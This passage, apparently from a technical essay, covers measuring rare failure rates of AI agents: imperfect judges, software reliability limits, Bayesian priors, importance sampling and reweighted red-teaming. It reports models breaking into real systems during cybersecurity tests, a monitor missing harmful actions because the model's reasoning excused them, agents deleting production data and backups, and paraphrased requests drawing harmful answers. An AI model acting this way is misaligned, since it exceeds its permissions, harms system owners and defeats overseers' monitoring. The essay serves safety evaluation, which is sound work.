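So far the counts have assumed a perfect judge. Let $s$ be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and $a$ the share of harmless rollouts that it flags by mistake. The share of all rollouts that it flags is then

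$$q = sp + a(1-p).$$

If an agent fails once in 100,000 rollouts, and a judge flags every real failure but also one harmless rollout in 1,000, a million rollouts will produce about ten real failures and 1,000 false alarms. The judge is right 99.9% of the time, which would be excellent for most purposes, but about 99% of the rollouts it flags are harmless, and the measured failure rate is about 101 times the true rate.

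Subtracting the false alarms with the formula $p=(q-a)/(s-a)$ can't reliably reveal ten failures in a million rollouts, because the number of flagged rollouts varies by about 32 from one set of a million to the next through chance alone. The false alarm rate $a$ also has to be known very precisely, since a 1% error in it shifts the estimate by as much as the true rate. Measuring $a$ that precisely would take about 10,000 false alarms, and therefore ten million rollouts already known to be harmless.

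Rechecking the flagged rollouts works much better. A person can read 1,010 transcripts, though not a million. If the second check also has a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about one false alarm will remain beside the ten real failures. Independence is doubtful if the second judge is the same model as the first, since whatever misled it once may mislead it again. Rechecking is easy when the count is very small. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% in the AISI scenarios rests on a single rollout, so one wrong verdict could account for all of it, and one careful reader could determine whether that verdict was right.

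Rechecking flagged rollouts doesn't find the failures that the first judge missed. If the first judge flags half of the real failures, the measured rate will be half the true rate even if the second check is perfect. Checking a random sample of unflagged rollouts rarely helps, because missed failures are rare. If there are ten among a million unflagged rollouts, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one. Evaluators can instead give the judge rollouts with known failures and see how many it catches, but a judge that catches these may still miss kinds that nobody thought to include.

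Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

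The second stage could reject false alarms among the 9.2 million transcripts, but it was not applied to the other 98%, so the search would have missed any incident without the expected signs. Finding the four known incidents again is mildly reassuring, but four cases are too few to show that the search misses little. Even a search that missed one incident in five would find all four 41% of the time.

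Misses are especially worrying when the agent's words can influence the judge. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these incidents, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as justified. If the most harmful rollouts also contain the most persuasive excuses, a judge that reads the reasoning will miss them.

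### Rates too low to test

Engineers met these limits in software for aircraft and nuclear plants decades before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, one failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

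Finding and fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs and extrapolated how their failure rates fell as programmers removed bugs. Assuming a system that processes ten inputs a second, they estimated that just finding the last bug that had to be removed would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years for each program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the ones that remain are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In a command and control system they examined, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364.

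A repair also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because it can introduce a new fault. Retraining a model after finding a harmful action has the same effect. The retrained model has a different policy, so the old clean runs are evidence about its failure rate only if there is reason to think that the training did not change the relevant behaviour.

Butler and Finelli showed that testing becomes feasible for a system that rarely receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while one that receives one input a month needs 16 days. They set the case of rare inputs aside because flight software is nothing like that. An AI agent's decision whether to delete a production database is much closer to it, since it may come up once a month and evaluators can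 replay it around the clock on many machines.

Even so, showing that a failure is very rare takes many replays. The first section gave one in a hundred million as the failure rate needed to keep the chance of any failure in a million runs to 1%. By the rule of three, showing at 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes 300 million replays without a failure. If each replay takes ten minutes and costs a dollar, running 10,000 copies in parallel would take about seven months and cost $300 million. A large company could do this for one decision point, but it could hardly do it for thousands of them and repeat the work for every new version of the model.

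Driverless cars are harder to test, at least on real roads, because nobody can speed up the traffic. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far these cars would have to drive to show they are safe. At the time, American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving day and night |
|---|---|---|
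| A death rate no higher than that of human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| A death rate 20% below that of human drivers | 5 billion | 225 years |
| The death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

The first row again comes from the rule of three, since three divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. The second row is still optimistic, because a fleet that really is 20% safer would have only an even chance of passing a test of that length. A fleet of 100 cars was large in 2016, when Google's had 55. A larger fleet would finish in fewer years but would still have to drive the same number of miles. Testing for injuries is much easier, because human drivers cause about 70 times as many reported injuries as deaths.

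In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts then become more important, above all whether the simulated environment and the program that checks the results can be trusted. For agents, these are the simulator and the judge.

Even a small doubt of this kind can limit what millions of replays show. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator never produces the conditions in which the agent fails, and that the agent's real failure rate would then be one in 1,000. The overall probability of failure is at least 1% of one in 1,000, or one in 100,000. More replays without a failure can't lower that minimum, because a faulty simulator would produce them too, so checking the simulator becomes more useful than running it again.

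### What a Bayesian has to add

A confidence bound identifies failure rates that fit the record poorly, but people usually want to know how likely the next run is to fail. Bayesian statistics can calculate this directly if given a prior, which is a distribution describing how plausible each rate was before the test. Littlewood and Strigini did this calculation for software in continuous use. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, software that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing has an even chance of running for another $t_0$ hours. This observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds to another billion.

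An observer with a strong prior can reach such a figure much sooner, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. The table below compares three observers who watch the same 1,000 clean runs.

| Belief before the test | Chance that the next run fails, before the test | After 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible | 1 in 2 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% chance that the agent never fails, otherwise as in the first row | 1 in 4 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
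| 50% chance that the agent never fails, otherwise a rate of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 21,000 |

The first two observers end up a factor of 1,000 apart. The third has learned almost nothing, because an agent that fails at a rate of one in 10,000 produces 1,000 clean runs 90% of the time, and one that never fails always does. The record rules out high rates but barely distinguishes between rates well below one in 1,000, so judging how plausible each of those is requires other information.

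The second observer's optimism depends on giving serious weight to the possibility that the agent never fails, and little weight to failure rates that are low but above zero. This is hard to defend for a language model because, unless the decoder cuts off unlikely tokens, every sequence of tokens has some positive probability, including the one that deletes the database. That probability may be too small to matter, but it could also be one in 10,000.

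Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether the record of a development method could justify a strong prior belief in the software it produces. If a developer's last ten products all met the requirement, and one starts with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next product will meet it is 11/12. The remaining chance of about 8% is large when the requirement is one failure in a billion hours. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones in the ways that matter, and they knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs. It is also uncertain how closely a new AI model resembles earlier ones, since its developer may have changed the data, the training and the tools all at once.

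The problem remains for driverless cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, describes a Bayesian reworking of Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Developers always take precautions that give some confidence in a car's safety, so the reworking estimates how much the driving adds to that confidence. This is more realistic than starting from ignorance, but the confidence after safe driving still depends heavily on the confidence before it.

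Another option is to require less reliability from the software and add separate safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that barred assessors from assuming a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, however well it had done in tests. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reduction in risk. Similarly, if an agent deletes a volume in one run out of 10,000 and the backup independently turns out to be unusable one time in 1,000, the data is lost in one run out of ten million. Showing the two rates separately takes about 33,000 trials without a failure, whereas showing the combined rate directly takes 30 million. The smaller number is enough only if the two failures are independent. At PocketOS they were not, because the command that deleted its data also deleted the backups.

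## Sampling from an altered model and reweighting

Direct sampling of a rare failure uses almost the whole budget on runs in which nothing goes wrong. Importance sampling avoids this by running an altered model, called the proposal, that fails often, and then correcting for the alteration.

Suppose an agent deletes a production volume in one run out of a million. An altered model does so in half of its runs because it makes every way of deleting the volume 500,000 times as likely. Each of its deletions therefore counts as 1/500,000 of a deletion. In 1,000 runs there are about 500 deletions, which add up to 0.001, and dividing by the number of runs gives one in a million. The relative error is about 3%. Direct sampling would need a billion runs to achieve the same error.

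### Why the correction works

Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability of rollout $\tau$ under the target model and $Q(\tau)$ its probability under the proposal. The failure rate is still the sum of $P(\tau)J(\tau)$ over all rollouts, where $J(\tau)$ is 1 for a harmful rollout and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing each term by $Q(\tau)$ changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an average over the proposal's rollouts:

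$$p=\sum_\tau P(\tau)J(\tau)=\sum_\tau Q(\tau)\,\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}\,J(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[w(\tau)J(\tau)\big],\qquad w(\tau)=\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}.$$

The ratio $w(\tau)$ is the importance weight. To estimate $p$, the evaluator draws $n$ rollouts from the proposal, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by $n$:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\,J(\tau_i).$$

On average, this estimate equals the true rate if the proposal can produce every failure the target model can, meaning that $Q(\tau) > 0$ wherever $P(\tau)J(\tau) > 0$. If the proposal can't produce some kind of failure, the estimate leaves out that part of the rate, and more runs don't help. The proposal doesn't have to produce harmless rollouts, because they add nothing to the sum.

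Language models usually meet this condition unless the decoder cuts off unlikely tokens. If the proposal's decoder discards a token that the target model's decoder keeps, every failure containing that token is missing from the estimate. The evaluator also has to calculate $P$ with the sampling settings the target model uses, since a different temperature would change the failure rate.

The best possible proposal is

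$$Q^*(\tau)=\frac{P(\tau)J(\tau)}{p}.$$

The ideal proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as the target model. Every weight then equals the failure probability $p$, so a single run gives the right answer and the variance is zero. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing $p$, but it is a useful guide because a good proposal makes all failures more frequent by the same factor.

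Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate along these lines. If $r$ is the proposal's own failure rate, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{D}{r}\right].$$

The term $(1-r)/r$ measures how rare failures are under the proposal, and it falls to zero if every run fails. $D$ measures how uneven the weights are. It is the variance of the weights among the proposal's failures, divided by the square of their average, so it is zero if all failures have the same weight. Direct sampling is the special case in which the proposal is the target model itself. All the weights are then 1, so $D$ is zero, but $(1-r)/r$ is about $1/p$.

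### A steady estimate that is ten times too low

An agent might delete a volume by writing the delete command itself (path A) or by running an old cleanup script that it hasn't read (path B). Suppose that B is nine times as common, but that the evaluator's proposal mostly raises A:

| Path to the deletion | Target model | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the agent writes the command | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.000002 |
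| B: the agent runs the script | 9 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 |

The true failure rate is one in 100,000. In a batch of 1,000 runs from the proposal, there is a 99% chance that path B never occurs. In that case, the evaluator sees about 500 deletions by path A, each with a weight of 0.000002, and estimates a rate of one in a million, a tenth of the true rate. Estimates from such batches vary by only about 3%. An evaluator who ran ten batches would have a 90% chance of getting ten nearly identical wrong estimates.

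In the other 1% of batches, B does occur, and its weight of 0.9 makes the estimate about 90 times too high. These rare overestimates make the average correct, so the estimator is unbiased. But someone who runs only one batch will usually get an estimate that is too low, and someone who runs many may well mistake a rare overestimate for a software error and discard it.

Here is the variance split for this proposal, for direct sampling, and for a better proposal that makes both paths 50,000 times as likely:

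| Method | Scarcity, $(1-r)/r$ | Unevenness, $D/r$ | Relative error with 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 100,000 | 0 | 1,000% |
| Proposal that raises mostly A | 1 | 81,000 | 900% |
| Proposal that raises A and B equally | 1 | 0 | 3% |

The lopsided proposal fails in half of its runs but is still hardly better than direct sampling. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage, which means the proposal gives some failures too little probability compared with how common they are under the target model. Raising A to 50% did no harm in itself, but the proposal left B's probability too low.

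The usual check on importance weights is the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

calculated here over the failures in the batch. It is roughly the number of equally weighted failures that would be as informative. Five hundred equal weights give 500, and if one weight dwarfs the others the figure drops to about 1.

In the typical batch above, all 500 failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 500, the maximum. If a single B turns up, it falls to 1. The formula uses only the failures that the evaluator happened to sample, so a path that never appeared can't affect it. Yang and colleagues note that, in their own method too, unseen failures can make the true unevenness arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high. They therefore treat it as rough feedback during training, not as proof of coverage.

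The weights of all runs, harmless ones included, should average 1, but checking this doesn't reveal that path B is missing either. Missing path B lowers the average by nine millionths, while chance alone moves it by about 3% in a batch of 1,000 runs.

Direct sampling would catch the error in this example. The expected number of deletions in 300,000 runs of the unaltered model is three, which would be very hard to reconcile with an estimate of one in a million. At a true rate of one in a billion, direct sampling would need too many runs. The best substitute is probably to build several proposals in different ways, because a path that is rare under one may be common under another. Agreement between proposals is weaker evidence if they are all based on the same idea of how the failure happens.

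### Why long runs are hard

A model writes one token at a time, so the weight of a rollout is a product with one factor for each token $y_t$:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}\frac{P(y_t\mid \text{everything before } y_t)}{Q(y_t\mid \text{everything before } y_t)}.$$

An agent's rollout also contains responses from tools and people. If the environment responds to the same calls in the same way whichever model is running, the probabilities of those responses cancel, and the product includes only the tokens the model wrote. Angell and colleagues write out this product for conversations with a simulated user.

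Small differences per token become enormous over a long run. Suppose that the proposal makes each token about 10% more or less likely than the target model does, at random. (The figures treat the logarithms of the factors as independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1.)

| Tokens written by the model | Typical size of the combined factor | Effective share of the sample |
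|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 24 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 22,000 | practically zero |

At 50 tokens, a thousand reweighted runs give about as much information as 600 equally weighted ones. At 1,000 tokens, some 20,000 reweighted runs are needed to match a single equally weighted one. An agent that works for an hour can easily write more than 10,000 tokens.

Measurements on real agents look even worse. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent before and after further training on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks at a computer's command line. Action by action, the two versions were fairly similar. The untrained version gave the trained agent's actions an average negative log probability of 12.2, compared with 10.3 for its own, and the distributions overlapped substantially. But over complete successful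 runs, including the written reasoning, the trained agent's output was around $e^{228}$, or $10^{99}$, times more probable under its own policy than under the untrained one.

That training wasn't designed to keep the two versions close, whereas someone building a proposal would try hard to do so. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a proposal by how natural its individual actions look.

### Harmful answers that take thousands of attempts

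Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to harmful answers from chat models. They first used direct sampling to find out how rare such answers are. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, without trying to get around the models' safety training. Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and then 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling.

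| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

So for most of these requests, Llama-3.1-8B was likely but not certain to refuse. More sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was sampled only a few times, but to more requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each was sampled more than about 1,000 times.

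The right-hand column is sensitive to false alarms because it counts a request if the judge flags even one of its 10,000 answers. If the judge wrongly flagged an average of one in 10,000 harmless answers, the column would include 63% of requests even for a model that never failed. Olmo-3-7B's figure is 17.9%, which implies that the judge made fewer errors than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but false alarms could still explain much of the lower figures.

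Angell and colleagues created their proposal model with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs. They found the direction in which activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, and weakened it so that the model refused less often. Failures remain rare if the steering is weak, but strong steering produces answers the target model would almost never write, which makes the weights uneven.

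They kept the proposal close to the target model in two further ways. One was mixing, in which each token's probability is a blend of the steered model's and the target model's. This guarantees that the proposal can produce everything the target model can, and it limits how much any one token can increase the weight. With an equal blend, each token can at most double the weight, though twenty tokens could still multiply it by about a million.

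The other was to have the steered model write only the beginning of the answer and the target model write the rest. Once the target model takes over, both sets of probabilities are identical, so every factor is 1 and the weight stops changing. This probably suits harmful requests well, because a model that has begun to comply will often continue.

They chose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point on a tenth of the requests, then used that single proposal for all 313. With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, most of the estimates were close to those from direct sampling with 10,000, which is 10 to 20 times as many. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for invented facts, which they tested with 20 leading questions each on two models. It reduced the number of samples needed more for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

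This comparison left out requests that produced no failures in 10,000 direct samples, since there was no measured failure rate to compare with. The method's accuracy is therefore mostly untested for failure rates below about one in 10,000, even though some of its estimates are far lower.

An independent test was less favourable to the steering method. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, compared it with their own method, which copies promising partial answers instead of altering the model. They gave each method 1,024 samples on Llama-3.1-8B and averaged the results of five repetitions.

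| Kind of harmful request | Rate from 10,000 direct samples | Steering estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 1.8% | 31% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 2.1% | 44% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% |

At these rates, a plain count of 1,024 answers would typically be off by about 19%, 16% and 62%, so the steering made the estimates worse. These failures are not very rare, and importance sampling helps little when direct sampling already works. Liu and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method. Still, the results suggest that how much importance sampling saves depends on the requests and on how carefully someone tunes the proposal.

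Liu and colleagues also produced a clear case of under-coverage. They had a small story-writing model continue a children's story and estimated how often a classifier would label the continuation toxic. The steering method's estimate was within 3% of the reference value. They then lowered the classifier's threshold, so milder stories also counted, and reused the same samples. The new estimate was 58% too low because the proposal was good at producing the worst stories, but its sample was missing the milder ones that now counted as toxic. An evaluator who broadens the definition of a harmful action after the runs are finished could get a similar underestimate.

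### What rewording does to a rate

Because each estimate needed few samples, Angell and colleagues could also measure how a rate depends on the wording of a request. They had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to make them more effective. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase the other four requests. The table shows two requests, each with the paraphrase that had the highest estimate.

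| Request and model | Original wording | Worst of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Demeaning someone over their gender, Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 0.15% |
| Demeaning someone over their gender, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 0.14% |
| Spreading xenophobia, Phi-4 | 9 in 10 million | 19% |
| Spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the contrast, but direct sampling confirmed the effect. For a subset of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to each original and 100 to its worst paraphrase. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the paraphrases. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

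The low figures deserve more suspicion than the high ones. An estimate of five in a trillion means that Phi-4 would almost never write any of the harmful answers in the sample. Phi-4 may really be that unlikely to answer harmfully, or it may have a more natural way of doing so that the steered model happened not to use, as with path B. Ten thousand direct samples are too few to show which explanation is right.

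An agent's situation includes the wording of its instructions and tool responses. If a paraphrase can raise a rate from less than one in a million to 28%, a very low rate measured at one decision point is weak evidence about the rate at another that merely looks equivalent.

### Down to one in a billion

Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful behaviour to find the steering direction, and some failures to tune the proposal. If a failure happens only one time in a billion, there may be no examples to learn from. Yang and colleagues designed their method, Iterative Unalignment, for this case. They train a copy of the target model to produce the failure more often, which changes its weights slightly, and use the copy as the proposal.

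Yes-or-no verdicts can't guide this training because at first they are all no. Yang and colleagues therefore use a separate search signal, which they can calculate from the model's token probabilities even when no failure occurs. For example, if the failure is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting data, the signal might be the probability of a delete command. The judge alone still determines what counts as a failure in the final estimate.

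Such a signal also favours runs in which the agent tries to delete something without the necessary permissions. The judge gives these runs a zero, so they only waste samples. A signal that is too narrow does more harm, because the training then makes only some failures common, which brings back the silent error with path B.

A penalty during training keeps the copy's token probabilities near the original's, and the measured effective sample size determines the penalty's strength. The copy keeps producing the same few easily found failures if the penalty is too weak, and still rarely fails if it is too strong.

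To find out whether an estimate of one in a billion is right, one needs to know the true rate, and measuring that to within 10% by direct sampling would take about 100 billion runs. Yang and colleagues got around this by choosing artificial events whose rates are easier to calculate. In most of their tests, the "failure" is that a certain token $v$, such as "Sorceress", appears somewhere in a short continuation of "Once upon a time". The rate of such an event is

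$$p=\mathbb{E}_P\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L}P(v\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\,\mathbf{1}\{v\text{ has not appeared yet}\}\right].$$

Each ordinary run contributes the probability, at each step, that the token would come next, even if the token never appears. With about a million runs, this method estimated the rate of a four-in-a-billion event with a standard error of 0.74%. If an agent's decision depended on a single token, such as "delete", an evaluator could likewise read off that token's probability instead of waiting for the agent to choose it. Real decisions rarely depend on one token, because an agent can begin the same harmful action in many ways.

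The tests covered 319 events on two models. GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, wrote up to 50 tokens, and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters wrote 10. One comparison used token events on GPT-2 Small with rates between one in 100 million and one in ten million, and outputs of 50 tokens. The method needed about 1,100 samples to put 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate, while direct sampling needed 92 million. Including training the proposal, the method took 37 minutes on one GPU, compared with almost 25 days for direct sampling. For events in this range of rates, the average saving was more than 800-fold at every output length and level of precision shown.

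For less rare events the cost of training can outweigh everything else. The table gives four events that required three particular words in GPT-2 Small's output:

| Words required | Rate | Saving in samples | Saving including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in this order | 0.26% | 12 times | none (59 times more expensive) |
| "a", "the", "king", in this order | 1 in 33,000 | 388 times | 1.4 times |
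| "the", "was", "connect", in this order | 1 in 800,000 | 2,090 times | 35 times |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 196 times | 11 times |

For the ordered events, the method broke even between one in 10,000 and one in 33,000. Allowing any order made estimation harder because the proposal then had to cover all six orders in roughly the right proportions. An agent can probably reach a harmful action in far more than six ways.

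Yang and colleagues also compared their method with one from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026). That method repeatedly rewrites the ends of outputs to push them towards a chosen score. It found none of the events that were rarer than about one in 100,000.

These results are impressive, but the task was easy because the token's own probability guided the search for it, which gave a nearly perfect signal. When Yang and colleagues applied a proposal trained for one word to events that also involved other words, the error grew with the mismatch. The gains were smaller on Gemma 2 than on GPT-2 Small, and they suspect that the weights are harder to control in larger models. Checking hundreds of events many times took so much computation that they tested only small models and short outputs, so nobody knows yet how quickly the method degrades with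 larger models and longer outputs.

The precision is also modest. An estimate within a factor of ten can distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but it is much less helpful if the acceptable limit is one in 100 million and the estimate is one in 200 million.

### Token probabilities and long agent runs

Calculating a weight requires the probability of every token in the rollout under both the target model and the proposal, so someone who sees only the model's text can't do it. Steering and retraining also require access to the model's parameters. A developer has all of this for its own models, but an outside evaluator depends on the developer's cooperation. Angell and colleagues hope for proposals that would need only the token probabilities and the ability to write the beginning of the model's answer.

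The probabilities also have to be accurate. If the software that calculates them differs from the software that runs the agent by 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, a weight over 10,000 tokens is wrong by a factor of 22,000. Errors in random directions would mostly cancel.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published work applying importance sampling to long agent runs of a frontier model. Angell and colleagues left reasoning models and multi-turn conversations to future work because of the compute required. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) covers two frontier models and estimates how often they use extreme amounts of computing resources, but the randomness it measures comes from which prompt the model receives, not from how a long run unfolds.

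The method would be most likely to work at a late decision point. Once an agent has found a powerful access token, it may decide what to do with it within a few hundred tokens of text. An altered model could generate only that text, and the target model could take over again before the importance weights became too extreme. This would estimate the failure rate from the decision point onwards, which the evaluator would still have to multiply by the probability of reaching that point.

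An altered model can't make every step towards a failure more common, because some steps depend on the environment. In the storage example from the second section, the sequence began with a credential failing, which happened in one run out of 100. To make that happen more often, the evaluator would have to alter the simulator as well. The environment's probabilities would then no longer cancel, and the weight would also have to be multiplied by the probability that the credential fails in real use, divided by the probability that it fails in the altered simulator.

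## Finding the situations in which a model fails

Altering a model to make a rare choice more common doesn't help if the model's choice in each situation is nearly fixed. Agent B from the first section, for example, always fails in one situation out of a hundred and never in the others. To measure B's failure rate, an evaluator has to find the situations in which it fails and work out how often they arise.

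### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

People usually look for failures by red-teaming, in which people or programs try inputs that seem likely to cause trouble. A red team that gets an agent to delete a production volume has proved that the agent's failure rate is above zero, but the input that caused the deletion might occur daily in ordinary use or almost never. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) stresses the same limit in software testing, where one failing input can't settle whether a program meets a required failure rate.

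Reweighting can turn a search for failures into an estimate of how often they occur in ordinary use. If the search tries situation $x$ with probability $Q(x)$ and ordinary use produces it with probability $P(x)$, each failure there counts as $P(x)/Q(x)$ of a failure, as in the last section. In principle this works for any red-teaming method, as Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, provided that someone can calculate the ratios. Nobody can do so when a person types whatever seems promising, because $Q(x)$ is unknown.

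Even with known probabilities, a good search can be a poor measurement. Suppose an agent deletes data in only two kinds of situation:

| Situation | Share of ordinary use | Failure rate there | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The volume has the wrong label | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| The disk is full | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Someone who just wants to see a failure should test the wrong label, which produces one at the first attempt. Someone who tests nothing else will put the overall rate at 0.1%, half its true value. The most precise estimate comes from choosing situations with probability

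$$Q(x)\propto P(x)\sqrt{p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the failure rate in situation $x$. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) derive this rule in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. In the example, it gives the full disk ten times as many tests as the wrong label, although both contribute equally to the rate. A wrong label always leads to the same result, while the result with a full disk varies and takes more tests to pin down. Sampling this way needs about 17 times fewer runs than direct sampling.

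The evaluator can also reuse the runs if the pattern of use changes. For example, if full disks become twice as common, reweighting the runs raises the estimate from 0.2% to 0.3%.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The rule requires $p(x)$, which the evaluator doesn't know. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind estimated it from earlier versions of the agent. They tested this in two simulations. In one, the agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, where the situation was a humanoid body's starting pose, the agent controlled the body and failed if it fell over.

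Of five trained humanoid agents, the median one fell once in 110,000 episodes. It had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and testing it on another 300,000 random episodes would still have left a 7% chance of seeing no fall.

Earlier versions of the agent had fallen far more often, and the training records showed in which poses. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the situation and the version of the agent. To estimate the final agent's failure rate, they drew situations from the ordinary distribution and ran the agent mostly in those the network rated dangerous. They weighted each failure in inverse proportion to the chance of selecting its situation. Discarding a situation took very little time because the network's prediction was much faster than running an episode. As with the proposals in the last section, a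 poor predictor makes the estimate noisier, but the estimate is still right on average if the predictor excludes no kind of failure.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, testing at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, using the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate, testing at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate, using the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

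The first two rows give the median over five agents. An estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the work of finding a failure by a factor of about 3,100, but reduced the work of estimating the failure rate by a factor of only 34. The second gain is smaller because an estimate also has to cover the less dangerous poses, while a search can stick to the most dangerous ones.

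Uesato and colleagues take the accuracy of their estimates as a sign that the predictor covered all the important kinds of failure. This inference is convincing because they had also run 20 million humanoid episodes to measure the true failure rate. An evaluator without such a measurement could miss a whole kind of failure, like path B in the last section.

They also tried rerunning the agent in the situations where it had failed during training. This found a failure after about 10,000 episodes for the median humanoid agent. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those situations and still fell in others. A developer who retests a model only on past incidents could similarly miss failures in other situations.

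The predictor works only if weak versions of an agent fail in the same places as the strong one. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure rate that is a product of two factors,

$$p(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g(x)$ describes how dangerous the situation is and $h(\theta)$ how failure-prone version $\theta$ is. If training makes the agent 100 times more reliable, its failure rate drops by the same factor everywhere, and the dangerous situations are still the same ones. The predictor can then learn $g$ from the many early failures. It doesn't matter if it gets $h$ wrong, because a constant factor cancels out of the estimate.

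An older version's failures can plausibly predict a newer version's for a humanoid, because a pose that is hard to hold is hard for every version. This is less plausible for harmful actions that take skill. In AISI's hundred scenarios, GPT-5.5 never attempted to deliver malicious code, while the newer GPT-6 Astra attempted it in 32% of rollouts. A predictor trained on GPT-5.5's record would have had no such attempts to learn from.

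To guard against a faulty predictor, Uesato and colleagues suggest also testing at random, and using the random test's result if it contains several failures. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone, but it can't reveal a faulty predictor when failures are too rare for random testing to find.

### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a language model's mistakes to learn where it fails. They replaced the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems with blanks, then filled the blanks in about 100,000 ways per problem. For each version, they took a majority vote over several of the model's answers. The vote removes most chance errors, so the majority answer to a given version is either nearly always right or nearly always wrong.
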